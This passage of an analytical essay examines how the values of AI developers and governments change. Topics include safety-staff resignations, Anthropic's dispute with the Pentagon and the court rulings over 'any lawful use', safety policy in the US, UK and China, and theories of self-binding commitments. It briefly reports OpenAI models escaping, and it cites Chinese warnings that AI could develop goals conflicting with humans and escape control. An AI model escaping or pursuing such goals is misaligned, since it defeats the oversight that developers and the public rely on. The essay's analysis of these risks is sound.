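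David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* on the website Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

These accounts come from insiders, but they do not show that either company's values changed. Someone may resign because the company has changed, because they have changed, or because the models have become more dangerous while everyone's values stayed the same. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety. His explanation is based on incentives, and he has little reason to flatter his former employer.

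Resignations can change a company's values. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, which removes its most effective critics. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees would argue for delaying a risky release. If ten of them resign, their share falls from 40 to 33 per cent. Those who remain may also find it harder to object, because they have fewer allies.

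But hiring can matter more than resignations. If nobody leaves and the company hires another 100 people, of whom 20 would argue for delay, the share falls to 30 per cent. AI developers have been growing so fast that recruitment may affect their values more than a few well-known departures. Resignations can also affect recruitment, if cautious candidates read about them and apply elsewhere. A resignation has a larger effect when the person leaving holds a key post, such as head of safety systems, with more influence over a release than most employees have.

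A month after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio admits to minimising colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing research he loved. Employees who stay to make their company safer should worry about the same motivated reasoning, because well-paid people with interesting jobs have strong motives to believe that staying helps.

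Staying at an AI company sometimes does help. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised concerns, which they could not have done if they had all resigned beforehand. Hubinger agreed with Coxon but could still influence how Anthropic tests its models. If everyone who shared their fears left, the companies would probably continue with less cautious staff. The case for leaving is stronger for people whose work mainly makes models more capable, as Coxon's did, because the company then loses that work as well as their advice.

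Employees who leave a developer do not necessarily lose access, either. Benton left for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI named METR in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) as one of four organisations whose assessors would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Outside assessors cannot vote on a release, but they do not depend on the developer for promotion.

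### Why the motives remain hard to read

All three companies cited competition in explaining their looser rules, while OpenAI's stricter rules followed dangerous test results and escapes by its own models. One would expect this pattern if the companies' concern about accidents stayed roughly the same while caution became a greater competitive disadvantage and accidents came to seem more likely. But the evidence for tightening comes mainly from one company in one year. Benton thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. If so, luck may also partly explain which company tightened its rules most.

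The most informative test would be to see whether a company restores its old safeguards once competition eases, but that has not yet been possible. A joint pause would come close to such a test. According to Siddiqui, Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers. Such a pause would remove Anthropic's main stated reason for not promising to pause, so if Anthropic still cares as much about accidents as it did, it should be willing to join on reasonable terms. The proposal alone is weak evidence of OpenAI's values, because a company risks almost nothing by offering to stop if everyone else does.

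A better test for OpenAI would be whether it keeps paying for the extra monitoring after it has sold shares to the public and people have stopped thinking about the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders would also need to see the internal risk estimates it made before each release. OpenAI has let assessors examine its models and safeguards, but those assessments may not show how its executives weigh a warning against a launch date.

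## What governments have come to want from AI

In February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its language model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that fight without human control. The Pentagon had accepted these limits for about two years before deciding that it no longer could. Anthropic kept them and lost the Pentagon's business.

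### How the Pentagon came to demand "any lawful use"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin describes what followed in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and the two sides dispute little of her account. Anthropic gave the agencies looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it kept two limits on use.

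The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. Officials seemed untroubled. They granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and told officials to write "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services.

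Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for unsupervised combat, a problem that better models might solve. Its objection to surveillance was partly about the law. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he might designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Or he might instead treat the company as essential to national security, and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

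Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even outside their defence work. Five days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

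### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had signed similar Pentagon contracts in July 2025. The contracts covered prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). By late February, xAI had agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the government punished Anthropic.

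OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" too, but said that its agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. These limits sound like Anthropic's, but they relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, which Anthropic thought insufficient. In a memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Google reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in April.

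Rivalry between suppliers therefore made Anthropic's refusal much less effective. If four suppliers each had an even chance of refusing, and decided independently, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that the military was testing models from all three rivals by June. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that in September the military was about to finish moving its classified work off Claude. Some of the rivals' staff disagreed with their employers, and a group from OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

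### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Lin's court in California heard the challenge to the designation under a military procurement law, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the one under a 2018 supply-chain security law (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026).

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could use a back door to disable Claude during a battle, but in court it retreated from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had gone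 beyond what the procurement law allowed. She also said that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had good reason to doubt whether Claude would work when needed, according to extracts in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026). Restrictions built into the model had blocked government users' requests more than once, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

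Lin had described what seem to be the same events more mildly. In her account, the blocked requests came from a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic quickly worked to fix the problem. The disagreement began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation.

The appeals judges also disagreed about the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers suppliers that might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The majority thought a supplier could manipulate a product just by controlling how it works, as a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant subversion. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that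 the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems more natural, because the words before "manipulate" describe sabotage and theft. On the majority's reading, almost any safety limit built into an AI model could expose its developer to a ban if the Pentagon considered the risk significant.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the courts settle the matter, other developers have to assume that refusing a contract term could cost them far more than the contract. Anthropic says its designation has already cost it billions of dollars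 in business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not Amodei. Katsas wrote that AI models might shut down during an operation or pick the wrong targets, and that the president and the defence secretary must weigh these dangers. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses.

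Michael said that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander could rely on that during a missile attack. If Anthropic may set such terms, a supplier with very different politics may too, and it could refuse to let its software help defend a particular ally.

The Pentagon also said that it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. If so, the dispute was about who decides how the military may use Anthropic's AI, and the military would have given up little by accepting the two exceptions. But that makes it harder to explain why the Pentagon fought so hard over them.

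Anthropic's best argument is that "any lawful use" covers more as AI improves. Suppose an agency can legally buy records of where 300 million people go and what they purchase. If an analyst needs half an hour to turn one person's records into a profile, profiling everyone would take 75,000 analysts a year. No agency would try it, so Congress has had little reason to forbid it. If a model can write each profile for ten cents, the whole job costs $30 million. Without any change in the law, the agency could then do something legislators never knowingly approved.

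Government lawyers also help determine what counts as lawful, and they redefined an "imminent" threat to justify targeted killings. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier that replaces its own limit with "any lawful use" therefore accepts a limit that its customer can partly change.

Congress should update the law. A company's contract is a poor substitute because it binds only one supplier, nobody voted for it, and the military can use another supplier. But Congress is slow, and in the meantime someone has to decide whether to permit uses that lawmakers never considered. The Pentagon has the stronger argument about who should have the final say, and Anthropic about whether existing law is good enough.

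Neither argument justifies the punishment. The Pentagon could have kept full control of military decisions by cancelling the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. In a similar analysis, Lawfare accepts that there were real questions about Claude's reliability but finds serious legal problems with what Trump and Hegseth did.

### Did the Pentagon's values change?

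Trump and Hegseth were both in office in July 2025, when the Pentagon signed the $200 million agreement with the limits in place, so a change of government cannot explain why it stopped accepting them. We also don't have good evidence that officials had come to want mass surveillance for its own sake.

The best fit is the idea that a state's interests grow with its power, especially the desire for independence that Bell found in Britain once it had a usable atomic bomb. A supplier's conditions matter little to an army trying out a chatbot, but much more to one that relies on it in combat. The United States went to war with Iran the day after Hegseth announced the designation.

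Routine use explains less here than it did for surveillance programmes. The Pentagon had routinely used Claude within the limits for two years, and Anthropic says its government customers praised Claude throughout. Competition between suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to insist, but does not explain why it wanted to.

The January memo applied to all suppliers, so hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the demand. But only Anthropic received the designation, after Amodei had publicly criticised the Pentagon's position, and Lin's explanation that this was retaliation is more convincing than a fear of sabotage. Officials were apparently willing to work with Anthropic despite the alleged sabotage risk when its model was good enough. Within weeks, the government was discussing how to use the company's new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun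 deploying it.

### From safety to competitiveness

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test these models. President Joe Biden had just ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government.

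Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later, he signed another order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July it published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*.

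This shift mostly reflected a change in who governed the United States, not in what the country wanted. In 2019, when language models could barely write a coherent page, Trump signed an order on maintaining American leadership in AI. His priorities stayed much the same while the technology changed enormously. Rivalry with China gave his officials a reason to put competitiveness first, but Biden's officials faced the same rival and still tried to combine competition with mandatory reporting. The shift was also less complete than the slogans suggest, since the 2025 plan called for testing frontier models for national-security risks.

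Britain is a better test of whether the same people changed their minds. The Labour Party won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for companies building the most powerful models. By February 2025, it had not introduced a bill. That month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

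The timing of the name change suggests that rivalry and dependence on an ally had changed the government's incentives. Ministers wanted AI investment to revive a weak economy, and they wanted a trade relationship with an administration that had made "safety" an unwelcome word. A change of government can't explain the new name, because Labour had kept the old one for seven months.

The institute's work changed little when it was renamed. Most of the dangers on its new list had been on the old one, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The government would have had little reason to pay for that if it had stopped caring about catastrophic risks. The delay to binding rules matters more than the new name, because it left developers free to decide which safeguards to keep.

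### Warnings from Beijing and Washington

In Chinese, *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so China's officials never had to choose between the words. China has also had the same leader, Xi Jinping, since it signed the Bletchley declaration. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction in September, Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

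On 16 November 2026, the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion", when AI improves rapidly, it could develop goals that conflict with what humans expect and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

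Rivalry alone would not explain such a warning, because the warning gives Chinese developers and officials a reason to hesitate. A change in beliefs is a better explanation. Losing control of models does more harm as they become more capable, so a government should worry more even if its values stay the same. But the essay did not call for anyone to slow down, and some readers think it expresses the journal's own view rather than a new policy. Chinese developers haven't slowed down. One of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the process *Qiushi* warned about.

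The American government has moved in the same direction under the same leadership. In June 2026, it directed Anthropic to halt foreign use of two models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the order as a sign that Washington had no settled procedure for dangerous models. An administration that cared only about American companies' lead would probably not have stopped one of them from selling abroad. The order also fits the pattern of growing interests, because a government that sees AI as a source of power will want a say in who gets it.

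Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "may be too super". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

These statements do not necessarily mean that either leader now cares less about winning. A limit that binds both countries does not make either fall behind, so a government can support it while refusing to accept the same limit alone. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

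Bessent's wording is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since an officer who approves a target after a few seconds is arguably involved. China's record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little detail.

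## Which changes of values to resist, and when binding oneself pays

The Pentagon officials who stopped accepting Anthropic's limits could say that two years of using Claude had taught them what an army needs, while their critics could say that having power had made them want more of it. Each side would be judging the change by its own values. The same problem arises when one person's values change over time, since their earlier and later selves would judge the change differently.

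In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind.

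Suppose he does change his mind, and tells her he has learned that peasants with small plots starve in bad years and that a large estate can pay for a school. He may be right, or he may just like being rich. Parfit thought she could reasonably treat the older man as a different person, who cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger one. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), a reply to Parfit, argues that the case is more complicated and that living by this view might be much harder than he allowed. Banks, for example, would struggle to collect loans from borrowers who had changed as they grew older.

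Courts are also wary of taking the earlier self's side. Someone who signs a contract to stay locked in a clinic until he loses weight can usually walk out when he gets hungry. The economist Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, considered why the law does so little to help people bind themselves. One reason is that it is often unclear which self is authentic.

Always siding with the earlier self would also have blocked changes that many people now endorse. If parents in 1900 could have bound their great-grandchildren to their values, unmarried mothers might still be outcasts. If Eisenhower and Dulles could have bound their successors to their 1953 view, later presidents might have treated atomic bombs as ordinary weapons. Doctors once made most decisions for their patients. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation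 of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, describe the rise of patients' autonomy as probably the most impressive shift in medical norms. They want people to think about how AI agents might change medical morality before hospitals widely adopt the agents, which is sensible because people whose values have already changed will find it harder to say what they have lost.

Before its values change, an actor may reject moral learning as firmly as value drift, but there are several ways to tell the two apart without relying only on the judgment of its earlier or later self.

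### Did the actor steer the change?

*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), the first in a series of essays on value change, argues that human values are malleable. A later essay by Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for several weeks until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, but Daniel chose to pursue it and could have stopped at any point.

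Ammann therefore judges a change by how far the person directed it and could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether jazz is worth loving. Some cases fall in between, such as that of a viewer whose video app keeps recommending jazz until he becomes obsessed with it. A developer that loosens its safety rules to keep up with a rival is in a similar position. Nobody has brainwashed its managers, but they can't easily stop without losing customers.

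The decline of shame about premarital sex is a hard case for this test. A girl born in the 1980s did not choose how much shame her parents taught her, and she could not have stopped her upbringing partway through. A girl born in 1890 had no more choice, and churches and courts helped her parents. Neither girl steered the formation of her values, so the test gives no reason to prefer the older values to the newer ones. It works best for adults, who already have values to guide their choices.

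Organisations raise a similar difficulty, because it is unclear whose control over a change counts. If a company's executives rewrite its safety policy after careful discussion, they have directed the change, but the researchers who joined because of the old policy may have had no say in it.

### Would the change have happened anyway?

If someone believes it is raining because she looked out of the window, the cause of her belief is also a reason to hold it. Philosophers call this kind of explanation vindicating. They call an explanation debunking when the cause is not a reason to hold the belief, as when someone believes it is raining because he wants an excuse to stay at home. A debunked belief may still be true, but the fact that someone holds it is poor evidence that it is true.

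When a belief suits the people who hold it, their holding it is poor evidence that it is true, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a developer's managers come to believe that pausing would do no good, a claim to which an outsider had given a 50 per cent chance of being true. If the managers would have reached this belief 90 per cent of the time if it were true and, because it suits them, 80 per cent of the time if it were false, the outsider should raise that estimate to only 53 per cent. If they would have reached it just 10 per cent of the time if it were false, the outsider should raise the estimate to 90 per cent.

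NASA's growing comfort with eroded rubber rings on the space shuttle fails this test. Its engineers would have become almost as comfortable whether or not the rings were safe, because even a shuttle with a 4 per cent chance of disaster on each flight returns safely 96 per cent of the time.

Values are harder to test than beliefs because we can't check them by observation. The philosopher Bernard Williams suggests a partial substitute in his collected political essays, *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). People who claim to have learned something that earlier societies missed should be able to explain the earlier mistake. Williams calls such an explanation a theory of error and complains that liberals rarely have one. He says they treat their principles as moral truths but struggle to explain why these became evident only in Europe, from the late seventeenth century onwards.

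He did not conclude that they should give up their principles. Everyone's political convictions come from an obscure mixture of beliefs, passions and interests, so that origin alone can't discredit a conviction.

The nuclear taboo, too, spread partly because it suited those who backed it. In 1950, the Soviet Union promoted the Stockholm Appeal, a worldwide petition to ban atomic weapons, when the Soviets had only a few and the United States had about 300. Governments with no bombs also had an interest in making them shameful.

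But people had also learned things about the bomb. Most Americans who approved of the bombings in August 1945 knew little about radiation sickness. In 1954, an American test at Bikini Atoll sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat that was outside the declared danger zone, and protests against testing grew. The earlier approval can therefore be explained as a mistake made with little knowledge of radiation's effects. The taboo also probably would not have become so strong if nuclear weapons had been no more destructive than ordinary bombs, whatever the Soviet Union wanted. On balance, the taboo's history supports counting this change in values as learning.

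### Would the people under the power accept it?

When a change in an actor's values affects its power over others, its own reasoning isn't the only thing that matters. Williams argues that a state which claims authority over people, instead of merely overpowering them, owes each of them a justification. Their acceptance is some evidence that the justification is good. But under what he calls the critical theory principle, their acceptance doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced it. For example, a government can't prove its legitimacy by indoctrinating children and then asking them, as adults, whether they approve.

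Williams thought this principle was sound but hard to apply, because it is hard to tell when power has "produced" a belief. For example, most citizens attended schools run by their government, and that schooling may have influenced their beliefs without "producing" them in the relevant sense.

American support for targeted killing is a hard case. A large majority approved of it in a 2012 poll, after years of official secrecy and selective leaks. The government had shaped what respondents knew by using its legal power to keep secrets, but it had not coerced them.

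Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is too strict in cases somewhat like this. Some citizens may accept their state's power because its exercise of power over other people is part of their identity. The state's power has then helped produce their acceptance, so the principle disqualifies that acceptance, even though nobody dominates these citizens. Aytac concludes that a theory of legitimate government needs a narrower principle.

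That is a reasonable objection to Williams's theory of the state, but it matters less for distinguishing learning from drift. If a practice generates its own support, that support is weak evidence that the practice is right, even if no one was wronged by how the support arose. Approval from people who had learned the facts from sources the government did not control would be better evidence. In 2012 that was barely possible, because the administration had published no casualty figures. Polls about AI will be open to the same doubt if people learn about AI mainly from AI companies' chatbots.

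The poll also asked the wrong people, because the strikes fell on Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, whose inhabitants had no vote in American elections. Williams's demand for justification does not clearly extend to them, since it applies to people over whom a state claims authority, and he held that a state claims no authority over its enemies. A test of acceptance for AI developers would have to cover more people than his does, because a model can harm people in countries where its developer has no customers or legal authority.

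The evidence for learning is therefore stronger for the nuclear taboo than for the acceptance of targeted killing. But none of these tests gives a result that an actor's earlier and later selves would both have to accept. At most, the tests make it seem more or less likely that a given change is drift. An actor that expects its values to change can still use that estimate to decide in advance how tightly to bind itself.

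### Why a rational actor would tie its own hands

It can be rational to give up options, even though having more is usually better. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), an essay by the political theorist Jon Elster, lists the reasons people bind themselves like this. They want to protect themselves against passion, a change in their preferences, or time-inconsistency, in which a plan that seems best today will no longer seem best when the time comes to carry it out. They can do so by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or avoiding finding out about it.

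Which commitment device works depends on the reason for using it. A month's delay protects people from decisions they would make in anger, because anger passes. It would not help Parfit's Russian much, because he will probably still want to keep his estates a month later.

Time-inconsistency can arise even if nobody's values change. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that settlers would gain 100 in total from living there, that floods would do 400 in damage, and that levees to prevent this would cost 150. Once the houses exist, the government should build the levees, because 150 is less than 400. Settlers foresee this and move in. The country ends up 50 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty, even though building the levees was the government's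 best available decision at that point.

If the government could bind itself never to build levees, nobody would settle on the flood plain, and it would never have to leave residents unprotected. If it can't bind itself, it can ban building on the plain instead. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem can arise even when the government weighs the whole future correctly each time it decides, because by then people have already settled there in the expectation of levees.

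Kydland and Prescott apply the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, a government can push unemployment below its usual level only by letting prices rise faster than people expected. People know that the government is tempted to do this, so they expect higher inflation from the start, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The background paper for the 2004 economics Nobel Prize, which the two shared, calls the consistency problem the key insight of their article.

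A developer may break a promise to pause development even if it cares about accidents as much as it did when it made the promise. The promise may attract cautious researchers and persuade legislators to wait before passing a law. By the time a dangerous model arrives, the researchers have joined and the legislators have waited, so the developer has already had much of the benefit and would now have to accept the losses from pausing.

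An actor can also bind itself to influence an opponent, an idea Schelling discusses in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. Burning the bridges deters the enemy only if the enemy knows about it. An actor that binds itself only against its own future self needs a commitment it can't undo later, but nobody else has to know about it.

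### When binding pays

The biblical story of Daniel shows how binding oneself can go wrong. King Darius of Persia signed a law that, for thirty days, condemned anyone who prayed to a god. He then discovered that his officials had designed it to trap Daniel, whom he trusted. Darius spent the day trying to save him, but no king could repeal a Persian law, so Daniel was thrown to the lions and survived only by a miracle. A chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster's book on self-binding, points out that the philosopher Spinoza cited these unrepealable laws approvingly.

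A simple calculation can weigh this danger against drift. Let *p* be the chance that a later change of values is drift, so that 1 − *p* is the chance that it is learning. Let *L* be the loss if the actor acts on drift, and *M* the loss if its commitment stops it from acting on learning. An unbound actor can expect to lose *pL*, and a bound one (1 − *p*)*M*. Binding pays when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*M*

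or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *M* / (*L* + *M*).

Suppose *L* is 100 and *M* is 20. Binding is then the better choice if the chance of drift is above one in six. An actor can think it will probably become wiser and still have reason to bind itself, because drifting while unbound would do five times as much harm as being bound when it would have learned. If *L* and *M* were both 100, it should bind itself only if it thinks drift is more likely than learning. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally amounts to a claim that *M* is large.

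An escape clause might reduce the loss from binding. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set out in advance different responses to different circumstances. Suppose a clause releases the actor in 80 per cent of the cases where it has really learned something. The clause's value then depends on how often it also releases an actor that has drifted. The table gives the expected loss, using the same *L* and *M*.

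| Chance of drift | No commitment | No escape clause | Clause opens in 20% of drift cases | Clause opens in 60% of drift cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 30% | 30 | 14 | 8.8 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 12 | 32 |

With a 30 per cent chance of drift, the stricter clause cuts the expected loss from 14 to 8.8. Of this, 2.8 comes from the learning it still blocks (0.7 × 0.2 × 20) and 6 from the drift it lets through (0.3 × 0.2 × 100). The looser clause raises the expected loss from drift to 18 and the total to 20.8, which is worse than a commitment with no clause but better than no commitment.

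A clause breaks even if it opens in about 37 per cent of drift cases. If the chance of drift is 50 per cent, the break-even rate falls to 16 per cent, so an actor needs a more reliable clause the more it distrusts its future self. A good clause is most valuable when drift is unlikely. When the chance of drift is 10 per cent, rigid binding does more harm than good, but binding with the stricter clause almost halves the expected loss.

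These figures assume that the actor's new values do not determine when the escape clause applies. If the actor decides for itself, as Anthropic would have done under its 2024 policy, a change of values will affect that decision too, and the actor will use motivated reasoning to justify invoking the clause. In the worst case it invokes the clause every time, and the expected loss at a 30 per cent chance of drift returns to 30, the same as if it had promised nothing.

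The calculation still faces the original difficulty, because the earlier self has to estimate *p*, *L* and *M*. A young socialist who is sure of his ideals will regard almost any change to them as drift. He could improve his estimates by finding out how many other heirs with similar ideals abandoned them, and whether their reasons would have persuaded someone who had inherited nothing. Ammann also warns that preventing a legitimate change of values can be a harm in itself, which would be a reason to set *M* higher than the practical consequences alone suggest.

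### Smokers who bet against themselves

The evidence is better for individuals than for companies. In a 1978 passage on *the multiple self*, Schelling compared a smoker to two people fighting for control, one who wants healthy lungs and one who loves cigarettes. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a way for the first person to restrain the second.

They worked with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, whose staff approached 2,000 smokers in the street. The bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account. A smoker who signed up deposited at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and could add more but not withdraw anything for six months. The bank then tested the smoker's urine for nicotine. It returned the money without interest if the smoker passed, and gave it to charity otherwise.

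Only 83 people, or 11 per cent, signed up. On average they put in about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. Even so, 66 per cent of them failed to quit.

A year after the offer, the researchers gave everyone they could find a surprise test with no deposits at stake. People who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who had not, depending on how the researchers treated people they couldn't test. Between 9 and 15 per cent of the comparison group passed, so the offer raised the quitting rate by more than a third.

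It is less clear that the deposits caused this. In the largest round of the trial, 49 of 515 people signed up, and about nine passed the later test. Even if none of the nine would have quit otherwise, they account for less than 2 points of that group's 3-point advantage. The rest came from people who had turned the account down. Giné and colleagues suggest that just hearing about it might have encouraged some people to quit, but chance could also explain part of the difference. Karlan was president of a company that offered similar contracts online, as the paper discloses.

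Self-binding is probably harder for firms than for smokers. A smoker's craving comes and goes, and many smokers want to quit even while they are smoking. If a company's values change, its managers may stay convinced that the new values are better and spend years looking for a way out of the commitment. A urine test can show quickly and fairly accurately whether someone has smoked, but nobody has an equally simple test of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A firm that binds itself may also lose business to competitors, a risk that a smoker who quits does not face.

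A company also consists of many people, so some of them usually end up binding the rest. Elster once thought of constitutions as a way for a society to bind itself, as Ulysses did. The historian Jens Arup Seip objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and notes that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. When a developer's founders write a safety commitment, they may mostly be restraining future executives and investors, who never agreed to it and may have the power to undo it.

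The Philippine trial also suggests who would volunteer for a binding commitment. Of the smokers who signed up, 74 per cent had said beforehand that they would quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who declined. Those who signed up were also less likely to smell of cigarettes when the bank's staff met them. If developers behave similarly, an optional commitment device will appeal most to those that already intend to be careful, and those most likely to drift will decline it.

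## Commitment devices open to AI developers and states

How tightly a commitment device binds depends on who can undo it, what they would lose by undoing it, how quickly they could do it, and who would notice. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in a day, without needing anyone's permission or paying a fine. The pledge's only protection was that the change would be public.

### Directors whom investors do not choose

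Shareholders elect the directors of most companies, so directors who give up a lot of profit for safety may lose their seats. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed what their directors must consider and who appoints them.

Each is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

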